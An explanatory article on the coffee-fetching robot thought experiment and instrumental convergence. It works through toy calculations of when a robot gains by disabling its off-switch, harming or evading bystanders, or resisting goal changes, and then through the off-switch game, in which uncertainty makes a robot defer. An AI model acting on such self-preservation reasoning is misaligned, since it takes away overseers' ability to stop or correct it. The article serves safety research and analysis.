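# The coffee-fetching robot and the off-switch as popular illustrations of instrumental convergence

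## The coffee robot, its off-switch and the claim they illustrate

The coffee-fetching robot is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, uses it to explain to general audiences why a machine with a harmless task might stop people from switching it off. Someone sends a robot to fetch coffee, and the robot is intelligent enough to work out that the errand could fail if a person switches it off along the way. If its only goal is to deliver the coffee, it has a reason to disable its off-switch first. Russell sums up the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Popular videos make the same point with a robot that makes tea.

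The story illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals make the same instrumental goals useful, including staying switched on. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, in this case delivering coffee. An instrumental goal is one an agent pursues only because it helps achieve a final goal, as disabling the switch helps the robot deliver the coffee. The robot also has a fixed objective, meaning that it treats its goal as complete and certain, so nothing people do counts as evidence about it. If its owner lunges for the switch, the robot treats this as an obstacle to delivering the coffee, whereas a human assistant would suspect a misunderstanding about the errand. "Off-switch" means any way for people to stop a machine, such as pressing a red button or pulling the plug.

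### How the line took shape

The robot appeared in print in June 2016, in Russell's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, an article for general readers in Scientific American. He wrote that a robot with "the sole directive of fetching coffee" would have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. It would try to preserve itself, he argued, because it "cannot achieve its original purpose if it is dead", not because self-preservation is innate or introduced by humans. This is close to the slogan's familiar wording, which appears in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper Russell co-wrote that models the situation as a game between a human and a robot. The paper credits the slogan to the magazine article, although the article does not contain it word for word.

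Russell argued that machines would have reason to preserve themselves before he used coffee to illustrate the point. In *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, an undated set of slides apparently from about 2015, he states that any primary goal is more likely to succeed if the system ensures its own continued existence. His sample goals are calculating pi, making paper clips and curing cancer. Coffee appears in his 2015 essay for the online magazine Edge, where a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee in the morning and learns something about when people value it. That essay doesn't mention an off-switch. Russell had combined coffee with the self-preservation argument by the time of a 2016 colloquium series at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. In his slides for the series, *AI: The Story So Far*, he writes that "it's just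 hard to fetch the coffee after you're dead".

*Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017) and the shorter *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2017), two slide decks from January 2017, both contain the exact slogan. So Russell was already using the line when he spoke at the TED conference later that year. The TED talk presented it more dramatically and to a large audience (one transcript page lists nearly 1.5 million views).

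In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) spoke as a machine that had been told to fetch the coffee. It reasoned that it might fail if someone switched it off, so it would disable its off-switch and defend itself against any interference. Russell told the audience that if they remembered one thing from the talk, it should be the slogan, which they should repeat to themselves three times a day. He compared the case to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the mission of the computer HAL brings it into conflict with the crew. An astronaut outwits HAL and switches it off, but Russell said we might not be so lucky. Later in the talk he used the same errand with a real laboratory robot, a PR2, which has a big red off switch on its back. In this version the robot disables the switch and then decides to "probably taser all the other people in Starbucks" who might get in its way. The taser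 is a joke, but it widens the claim, because the robot's reason for disabling the switch also applies to customers who might interrupt it.

Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) makes the argument more cautiously on page 141. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Conitzer, quotes the passage in full. The machine must now be "sufficiently intelligent", and it fails only if someone switches it off before it has completed its mission. Under those conditions, Russell writes, the goal of fetching coffee makes disabling the switch a "necessary subgoal". He extends the point to curing cancer and calculating the digits of pi, two of the goals in his older slides. The passage omits the taser, but Russell kept it in his lectures. His September 2020 slides, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, lay the argument out as a syllogism and still end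 with tasering the other Starbucks customers.

### The thesis behind the coffee

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), a paper by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, argued that very different goal-seeking systems would share certain tendencies: they would protect themselves, guard their goals against modification, and acquire resources. In an accompanying talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he illustrated the argument with the most innocent machine he could think of, a chess robot, which predates the coffee robot. If someone turns the chess robot off or destroys it, it plays no more chess. Any action that allows this ranks very low on the robot's own scale of values, so the robot will act to prevent it. Omohundro anticipated the objection that "you can just unplug it", and replied that the robot would try to stop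 you. He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether it runs on neural networks or theorem provers.

In his 2015 essay, Russell credits Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom with explaining the danger of combining capable machines with the wrong goals. Omohundro kept refining the chess version. In January 2016, five months before the coffee robot appeared in print, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduced the argument for self-protection to a single conditional about a player who plays no chess once turned off. Omohundro reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it. He thought the same logic applied to "almost any simple goal", with exceptions he called perverse, such as the goal of turning yourself off.

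Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". This qualification is easy to lose in retelling, but it limits the thesis to what happens when designers do nothing in particular to prevent such tendencies, and leaves open how hard prevention would be.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and its most exact wording. He avoided the word "drive" because to him it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He calls some instrumental values convergent in the sense that attaining them makes an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". From this he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. The thesis doesn't cover every goal or situation, and it concludes only what is likely for many agents, so a single agent that lets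 people switch it off would not refute it. A few lines earlier, Bostrom makes a looser and stronger claim about "almost any intelligent agent" and "almost any final goal". But he labels the formal statement as the thesis, and it is more defensible.

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation also assumes a final goal that "extends some way into the future". An agent that still exists later can often do more to achieve such a goal, so it has a reason to survive. Bostrom concludes that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would still care about it instrumentally, "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. He adds that software agents able to copy themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular body. The coffee robot has a single body and, as Russell tells the story, no duplicate to take over the errand, which strengthens its reason to protect itself. But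 its goal lasts only for the trip to the café and back, which weakens that reason.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell predicts that AI systems will take steps in advance to keep themselves running, "given more or less any definite objective". Conitzer rightly stresses the "more or less", since his own paper explores giving an AI the primary goal of being shut down. The word "definite" also matters, and means what the definitions above call "fixed". Russell says in the TED talk that the failure follows from having "a concrete, definite objective", and he writes in slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019) that a robot with uncertainty about its objective "won't behave this way". Bostrom's thesis has no such condition. Russell needs it because his proposed remedy is to remove it by building machines that are unsure what people want.

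In other respects Russell claims more than Bostrom does. He omits the range of situations, and he says what "we can expect" of AI systems generally, while Bostrom says what many agents are likely to pursue. In a Vanity Fair interview, Russell went further and said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its existence. The interview is excerpted in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of a 2019 online exchange among AI researchers. Taken literally, the claim is false, as Omohundro's self-terminating goal shows, but it is probably unfair to read an interview remark so literally. The version worth testing combines Bostrom's wide range of goals and situations with Russell's condition that the objective be fixed.

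### What Russell uses it to answer

Russell often introduces the off-switch by quoting Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. In a 1951 BBC radio lecture, Turing discussed machines that think more intelligently than people and mentioned that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell read this out near the start of the TED talk and later presented the PR2 scene as a test of whether you can switch the machine off "as Turing suggested". In the shorter of the January 2017 decks, the quotation comes directly before the slide with the coffee line.

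Using the remark as a foil is a little unfair to Turing, who assumed a working off-switch only for the sake of argument. His sentence begins "Even if we could" and ends with the thought that "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Russell's 2020 slides quote a different passage, in which Turing says we would have to expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Other people have held outright that a dangerous AI is no great worry because people can always switch it off. In the 2016 article, Russell attributes this "unplug" objection to unnamed others and answers that they talk as if superintelligent machines were too stupid to think of that possibility.

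Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, told the BBC that robots would not turn on people as they do in films, because nobody would build them with human drives such as hunger, power or self-preservation. On this view, a machine resists shutdown only if someone has given it a survival instinct, meaning a drive to go on existing for its own sake. Russell called the claim "simply and mathematically false" in the Vanity Fair interview and offered the coffee robot as a counterexample, which he backed with a toy decision problem in the 2019 exchange. The robot's self-preservation is instrumental, meaning that it avoids shutdown only because shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot that is, all else equal, "completely indifferent between life and death" but must still avoid shutdown whenever shutdown would keep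 it from its goal. More recently, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) contends that tales of an AI developing the will to survive reveal more about us than about language models.

Russell's longer deck from January 2017 puts both objections on one slide, in a list of bad reasons for not paying attention to the risk. He answered "we can just switch it off" with "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that". He answered the advice not to put in human goals like self-preservation by writing that death isn't bad in itself, followed by the coffee line. The coffee line there answers only the second objection, while the reply to the first relies on the machine's intelligence. The 2016 article separates the two objections in the same way. The TED talk combines them, so a listener could easily think that one story had answered both.

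The two uses of the example need different evidence. To answer LeCun, Russell needs to show that a machine with no survival instinct can still have a reason to block its off-switch, and a very simple model might be enough. The unplug objection is about whether people can stop a machine. A reason to resist doesn't settle that, since a robot could have an excellent reason to disable the red switch on its back but be unable to reach it. The machine would also have to foresee the shutdown, have some means of preventing it, and succeed against people who may be watching for such an attempt.

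## Whether a fixed goal gives a machine a reason to block its off-switch

Russell's slogan compresses an argument that needs four premises:

1. The machine chooses whichever action gives it the best expected success at its goal.
2. It understands that a shutdown would lower that success.
3. It can do something about the switch, or about the people who might use it.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs what it would gain by doing so.

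Expected success is the probability-weighted average over the possible outcomes. None of the premises involves fear or a wish to live, but they exclude most everyday machines. A vending machine doesn't meet the second premise because it has no model of its own shutdown, and a robot arm bolted to a bench doesn't meet the third because it can't reach its plug across the room. Most of the published disagreement is about the fourth premise and about whether the argument holds for most goals or only for some.

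### The errand as a calculation

Researchers usually model such choices as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which is roughly a one-player board game involving chance. An MDP consists of situations, called states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and rewards attached to some of the states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the player got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. The coffee errand needs four states: under way with a working switch, under way with a blocked switch, switched off, and coffee delivered.

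Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 and no coffee is worth 0. The robot always succeeds if it keeps running, but someone may switch it off on the way, with probability p = 0.1. Blocking the switch lowers the coffee's value by c, because it takes time and the coffee gets cold. After a shutdown, someone else fetches the coffee with probability q.

If the robot leaves the switch alone, the coffee arrives with probability (1 − p) + pq, which equals 1 − p(1 − q). If it blocks the switch, the coffee is certain to arrive and the errand is worth 1 − c. So blocking is worthwhile only if the expected gain, p(1 − q), is greater than c. That gain is 0.1 cups with no replacement and 0.01 cups with a replacement who succeeds nine times in ten.

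The replacement matters only if the goal is for coffee to arrive. If the goal is for this particular robot to deliver it, q drops out and the gain from blocking the switch returns to 0.1. Two engineers could write down what sounds like the same errand and build robots that differ tenfold in how much they gain by blocking the switch.

The gain from blocking can also be negative. Suppose the robot delivers the coffee only 80 percent of the time, while its replacement would deliver it 90 percent of the time. The gain is then 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.9), or −0.01, and the robot would do slightly better by pressing its own switch. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024. As Thorstad (2026) presents it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the theorem concerns an agent that can prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, leave it alone, or press it. Under six assumptions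 about its preferences, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is not pressed, and presses the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when it is.

Once the robot has delivered the coffee, shutdown no longer affects its goal, so any downside to blocking the switch makes blocking a loss. A robot whose job never ends can have a strong reason to block it. Suppose the robot brings one cup every morning indefinitely, each morning carries a 10 percent risk of permanent shutdown, and each cup counts for 99 percent as much as the previous day's. With the switch blocked, the deliveries are worth 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 of today's cups. With the switch working, they are worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 8.3. The robot would therefore give up almost 92 cups to block the switch.

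| Errand | Cost below which blocking pays (in cups) |
|---|---|
| One cup, no replacement | 0.1 |
| One cup, replacement succeeds 90% of the time | 0.01 |
| One cup, already delivered | 0 |
| A cup every morning, no replacement | 91.7 |
| A cup every morning, replacement succeeds 90% of the time | 9.2 |
| A cup every morning, no replacement, daily risk only 0.1% | 9.1 |

The last row shows that a machine can have a strong reason to interfere with even a rarely used switch. Over an endless job, a one-in-a-thousand daily risk of being switched off gives the robot a far larger reason to interfere than a one-in-ten risk does over a single errand. This is why Bostrom's condition that the final goal extends some way into the future matters so much.

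### The argument on Facebook in 2019

In September 2019 LeCun posted an article he had written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, in which they argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover. Russell answered in the comments with a toy MDP, reproduced in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, in which the agent's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A "human" has some probability, "however small", of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the agent "will necessarily press that button", and that nobody could address the point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

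He was right about the MDP he described. It has no replacement, and he mentioned no penalty for pressing the button, so q and c are both zero and any p above zero is enough. But "necessarily" and "however small" hold only if pressing the button carries no penalty. If the penalty is a hundredth of a cup, the agent should not press the button when the human's chance of intervening is below 1 percent.

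LeCun's first objection was that the robot's drive to stay on ends once it has brought the coffee. At that point, he wrote, "You can turn it off." That is correct for a single errand, and nobody in the thread disputed it. But it doesn't help while the robot is still on its way, and it doesn't apply to a job without an end, such as making coffee every morning, which a household is more likely to want from a robot than a single cup.

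He also said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguard terms, and rather incompetent to leave out a way of adding terms later. He compared this to building cars without brakes. In the calculation, a safeguard term adds to c. For the single cup, a penalty of slightly more than 0.1 for touching the switch removes the incentive. For the daily robot, the penalty has to exceed 91.7 cups, so the designer needs a fair idea of how much is at stake. The penalty must also cover every other way of preventing shutdown, such as locking the kitchen door. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such caveats to write each one into an objective, and that commercial pressure pushes companies to make money from AI before it is safe enough.

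Russell replied that people constantly deploy wrong objectives. When the AI researcher Francesca Rossi asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values, he answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time". He gave the example of social media systems that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell said this supported his point, because Facebook had stopped when it found that the objective was wrong.

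The Facebook example supports both of them. The company gave the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, then replaced that objective. The software did nothing to prevent this, presumably because it had no model of its own replacement and so did not meet the second premise. The episode is good evidence that capable engineers leave out safeguards, but not that a machine with a fixed objective resists correction. Russell conceded that Facebook had fortunately been able to reset the objective. But he added that the platform sits inside a corporation built to maximize profit, and said of the corporation, "we cannot switch it off".

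LeCun thought that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he argued, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate others. For a machine that satisfies the first premise, the instrumental goal is weaker only in some cases. Blocking the switch is worth p(1 − q), which is small when a shutdown is unlikely or a replacement is available. When a shutdown is certain and there is no replacement, blocking the switch is worth as much as the coffee itself.

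Zador disputed the step from self-protection to violence, asking why switching off the human would be the optimal solution. He argued that a robot that is not omnipotent would run a considerable risk by harming people, because they would retaliate, perhaps with "protector robots" built for the purpose. An omnipotent robot would have countless other options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around the switch. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in the Markov decision process as he defined it, and that researchers also want to prevent robots from becoming impossible to switch off.

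Zador's point about retaliation is a good one, and the calculation can include it. If an attempt to block the switch provokes people into stopping the robot with probability r, the gain becomes (p − r)(1 − q) − c. With p at 0.1 and r at 0.3, interfering is a mistake even if c is zero. The risk of retaliation makes violence and crude sabotage less likely as long as people are watching and able to respond. But the forcefield example is enough for Russell's argument, since a robot behind a forcefield has blocked its off-switch without hurting anybody.

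LeCun's remaining objections were about whether resistance would succeed, not whether the machine would have a reason to resist. He said that physical attacks can stop a machine however intelligent it is, and that a second machine designed only to neutralize it would win if it had similar computing resources. Russell called Zador's version of the second-machine proposal "frankly terrifying". Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who was trying to mediate, took Russell to mean that the defensive robots would carry weapons and could have wrong objectives themselves. LeCun answered that they would be more like police, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

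Bengio summarized the disagreement as being about whether people can handle the misalignment between a machine's objective and their own values. He thought this was uncertain, but that it was reasonable to think they would be able to in the future. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk when the stakes were existential. He also worried that someone acting stupidly or greedily might release a dangerous system even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. By the end, hardly anyone still contested the toy result, and the dispute had moved to how often people would build machines that resemble it.

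### From one goal to most goals

The coffee calculation starts from one given goal, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about a wide range of goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about what is optimal for "most" reward functions, which assign rewards to the states of a Markov decision process (MDP). *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) gives a simplified version.

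Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could expect to do from there onward, averaged over the reward functions it might have. The power of state s is ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)], where E is the average over reward functions, V*(s) is the value of the best policy starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. They subtract R(s) because power concerns the future. The discount rate γ is the weight on the next step's reward (0.99 for the daily robot).

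*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* defines "most" by taking a reward function and shuffling which states carry which rewards. If the futures available from one state include a copy of all those available from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has at least as much power under most of the shuffles. A second theorem shows that moving toward the larger set of futures also tends to be optimal, provided that no other action leads to those futures.

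Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. Suppose a robot can end up permanently in one of three states, Off, Coffee or Tea, and the rewards 3, 2 and 1 are assigned to them in some order. Off gets the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders. In the other four, the robot does better by staying on and choosing a drink. With nine drinks instead of two, Off gets the highest reward in only one order in ten. Turner and colleagues concluded that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

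The theorems assume an agent that follows an optimal policy in a finite MDP. The result about shutdown also depends on treating "off" as a single dead end. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. In the miniature example, if Off is split into four versions that differ only in the color of a status light, some version of Off gets the top reward in two thirds of the orders. Thorstad sympathizes with the reply that a sensible agent would value all four versions alike, but points out that accepting it means giving up the way of counting that produced the original result.

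He also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from the shuffles. A person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 has a shuffled counterpart with those values swapped. That doesn't mean the person could easily have become a robber, because upbringing doesn't produce values at random. Training doesn't either, though it is much less well understood than upbringing.

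Turner himself came to doubt a different step, and now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as specifying a trained system's goal. He argues that reward during training works more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the system, and that what the system ends up pursuing is a separate question. If he is right, a theorem about most reward functions does not by itself apply to most trained machines.

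Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to close part of that gap in 2023 by studying the goals an agent might learn. As Thorstad describes their model in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behavior in the states it met during training. For every such function that favors shutdown in an unfamiliar state, they can construct an equally likely one that opposes it by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. With enough such states, a preference for shutdown becomes arbitrarily unlikely, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. Thorstad objects to the assumption that these functions are equally likely. He writes that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if albino snakes never came up in training.

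### Other goals and larger stakes

Thorstad also has two objections to Omohundro and Bostrom's informal argument. The first is that an agent may have many final goals. Staying switched on may help with one of them and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want. We can't infer what an agent will do from the fact that survival helps it get coffee unless we also know its other goals and how it weighs them all. In his other paper, Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

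This objection again concerns premise four, which Russell's robot satisfies by stipulation because it cares only about coffee. The objection therefore doesn't change the result for that robot, but it does show that the result can't be quickly extended to machines in general. How reassuring this is depends on whether a machine has other goals and gives them enough weight. In the table, valuing the owner's wishes at half a cup of coffee would keep the robot from blocking the switch on any single errand, but would make almost no difference to the daily robot.

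Thorstad also objects that the conclusion is too weak to support arguments that AI threatens human survival. Those arguments depend on agents resisting shutdown in the particular situations where carrying on would cause a catastrophe. Showing that agents resist in a wide range of situations doesn't establish this, because a catastrophe would also wreck many of the goals an agent might have. For example, a robot whose goal is to bring coffee to customers couldn't achieve it if there were no customers left. Thorstad allows that someone could add the missing premise, for instance that the agent places no final value on human welfare, but this would be a strong premise that needs its own defense. The objection is a little unfair to the coffee story, since Russell's MDP is about one robot and one human, but it is fair to anyone who argues from that story to human extinction without supplying the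 extra steps.

### Goals drawn at random

Bostrom argues that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a careless designer could end up with a machine that pursues almost anything. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow takes this literally by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then uses decision theory to work out what she would probably do.

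Gallow assumes that no possible world is likelier than any other to satisfy Sia, his hypothetical agent. He also assumes that her satisfaction with each world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as the same amount below it, and that learning how much she likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes another. It follows that in a one-off decision between any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, including when the choice is between blocking the off-switch and leaving it alone. Gallow concludes that we shouldn't think her more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival.

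He does find three biases. When her desires are drawn from a normal distribution, Sia leans toward actions that leave less to chance. She also leans toward choices that give her more choices later and, in many simple decisions, toward keeping her current desires. Suppose she can choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will certainly take the first prize if she lets someone change them. Keeping her desires gives her the better of two random values, while changing them gives her a single random value. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is better two times in three.

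Gallow uses an example to show that none of this amounts to a bias toward staying alive. Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. If she picks a whole plan at the start, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices.

Readers of an early draft raised two objections. The first was that comparing actions in pairs addresses the wrong question, because nearly all of an agent's best plans could begin with the same useful step even though, in any pair of plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. The second was that real agents value similar worlds similarly, so the assumption of independence is badly wrong. Gallow responded to such criticism by inviting objectors to name the probability distribution they would use instead. He also admitted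 that he had "no idea" which of two opposed biases would be stronger in one critic's example.

The pairwise reply seems right about multi-step plans, and Gallow's own bias toward later choices partly addresses it. In any case, a coffee robot's goal isn't chosen at random. Its owner wants coffee, and the robot either pursues something close to that or has gone wrong in a way that reflects its training. Gallow raises this concern about Bostrom's argument and sets it aside. In one of his examples, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. He says it would be irrational for her to enhance her own cognition or hoard resources, because that would keep the customer waiting. He does not say that she could do without staying switched on until the milk arrives.

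In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies to Gallow that if a goal requires a machine to keep operating for some time, stopping the machine early necessarily makes the goal less fully achieved. The argument doesn't depend on any distribution over goals. It applies to a robot whose goal is to deliver the coffee itself, but not when a colleague can deliver an equally good cup, because then the goal doesn't require this machine to keep operating.

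### What blocking the switch has to beat

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to some other action. He reaches this view after finding counterexamples to several baselines for judging whether an action makes success more probable. Whatever a man called Brett wants, eating people rather than poison will probably help him get it, but this gives nobody a reason to fear Brett unless those are his only choices.

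Sharadin applies the idea mainly to resources. He argues that acquiring extreme levels of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but that this is dangerous only if an agent can't choose a moderate level instead. Acquiring extreme rather than moderate levels doesn't help with easy goals, such as buying a stick of gum, or humble ones, such as belonging to the middle class. Even for an open-ended goal like calculating the digits of pi, he distinguishes having more resources from pursuing more. He says he would happily possess many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

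The coffee calculation is already contrastive, since it compares blocking the switch with leaving it alone. Sharadin's point is a reason to compare more options. With no replacement, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.9. If blocking it lowers the value of the outcome by 0.02, blocking is worth 0.98. Suppose the robot could instead ask its owner not to touch the switch for ten minutes, and that asking cuts the risk of shutdown to 1 percent but reduces the value by 0.001. Asking is then worth 0.989, so the robot asks. A story that offers only sabotage or passivity makes sabotage look more natural than it is. Still, the argument is weaker against self-preservation than against hoarding, because the robot needs a few minutes of operation to fetch the coffee but doesn't need more money than the coffee costs.

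### Changing the goal instead of stopping the machine

People often switch a machine off to alter it, and Bostrom's list of convergent goals includes keeping one's goals intact. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires this. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so there is no time at which it both has the goal and fails to take the means to it. The claim is limited, since keeping a goal usually does make success more likely.

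Southan and his co-authors target the tendency for which Gallow found the best support, but they ask a different question. Gallow calculates what an agent that maximizes expected satisfaction would probably choose, while they ask whether an agent that did otherwise would be making a mistake. Critics have objected that a machine whose decisions depend on its present goal would never decide to drop that goal. This seems right for the coffee robot. If it were offered a software update that would make it fetch tea, it would judge the update by how much coffee it expected to result, and would rate it very low. The timing problem may matter more for agents that can reconsider their ends, which the robot in the story cannot do. The problem also doesn't apply to plain shutdown, in which the robot stops before it has delivered the coffee.

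### The direction of the incentive and its size

A machine with a fixed, unfinished goal and no equally good replacement has some reason to lower its risk of shutdown, because p(1 − q) is positive. Russell's mathematics establishes this, and the objections from LeCun and Thorstad do not refute it. What the machine does depends on whether p(1 − q) exceeds what it would lose by interfering, including anything else it values and any retaliation it expects, and on whether another option would involve a smaller loss.

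Clark sides with Russell but concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". If the drawbacks of every way of weakening human control outweigh the benefits, he says, the machine has no incentive to act, only something like a regret. Sharadin thinks convergent reasons to do dangerous things, if they exist at all, are probably very weak.

Nobody has measured how much a real machine would gain from blocking its off-switch during a real task, and the table suggests why a general answer is unlikely. The gain is more than nine thousand times larger for the daily cup without a replacement than for the single cup with a good one, although the robot and the 10 percent risk are the same. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar conclusion about power in general. He finds at least some truth in the claim that many goals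 make power useful, but thinks it may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. He expects it to predict more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such an agent, once in power, would have little to fear from retaliation and could disable a switch easily. A PR2 in a crowded Starbucks would have to get past the other customers.

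## A robot that is unsure what people want and lets itself be switched off

All the calculations so far give the robot a fixed objective. In the second half of the TED talk, which short retellings often omit, Russell instead proposes a machine whose only objective is to achieve what people want. The machine doesn't know what that is and learns about it mainly by watching the choices people make. He then returns to the PR2 and its red switch. In his account, the uncertain robot reasons that a person might switch it off, "but only if I'm doing something wrong". It doesn't know exactly what would be wrong, but it doesn't want to do it, so it leaves the switch alone.

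This robot treats both an order to fetch coffee and an owner's lunge for the off-switch as evidence of what the owner wants. In an interview with Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, Russell described what people ask for as "evidence for what we really want", not the final truth about it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this reasoning into a game with one human, one robot and one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to the human. She acts on the true value of U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

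- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields U.
- It can defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits. The human then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which also yields 0.

Both players get the same payoff, because the robot's goal is whatever is good for the human.

Suppose the coffee robot is in a long line at the café and could push to the front. That would be worth +10 to its owner if she is late for a train and would be grateful, or −20 if she is a regular who would be mortified. The robot puts the probabilities of these cases at 0.8 and 0.2, so acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it asks first, and she switches it off exactly when pushing in would be bad for her, the result is +10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one. Deferring then has an expected value of 8, and the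 gain of 4 is the expected harm that her veto prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally when the human is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is at least zero and otherwise presses the switch. Deferring is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the robot were 99 percent sure that its owner would be grateful, asking would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.7.

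Uncertainty alone is not enough to make the robot defer. A robot that can't learn anything more about its objective may as well average over the possibilities and act as if it were certain. Suppose whoever holds the switch presses it at random half the time, whatever U is. Deferring is then worth 2, half the 4 the robot expects from acting, so it acts at once. The robot learns nothing from the press about what its owner wants, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a press to a lightning strike.

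This brings back the coffee robot's reasoning. In Russell's toy problem on Facebook, the chance that the human switches the agent off doesn't depend on whether anyone still wants the coffee, so the agent treats the human only as a hazard. In the off-switch game, the human presses the switch for a reason that matters to the robot's goal.

### When the person at the switch makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e. Acting at once is still worth 4, so the robot stops deferring once e exceeds one third.

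| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Defer to a rational owner | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Defer to an owner who errs one time in ten | +9 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Defer to an owner who errs one time in three | +6.7 | −6.7 | 4 |
| Defer to someone who presses at random half the time | +5 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

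When the robot would otherwise act, the error rate it can tolerate in its owner is the expected harm divided by the sum of the expected harm and the expected benefit. Here that is 4/(4 + 8), or one third. For the robot that is 99 percent sure, it is 0.2/(0.2 + 9.9), or about 2 percent. A robot certain that the action is good tolerates no errors, and it gains nothing by asking even a faultless owner. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains a similar result, that a robot without uncertainty disables its switch if the human is only boundedly rational.

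The constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. In their model, the human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If β is 10, the owner wrongly stops the good action 27 percent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 12 percent of the time. Deferring is then worth about 5.4.

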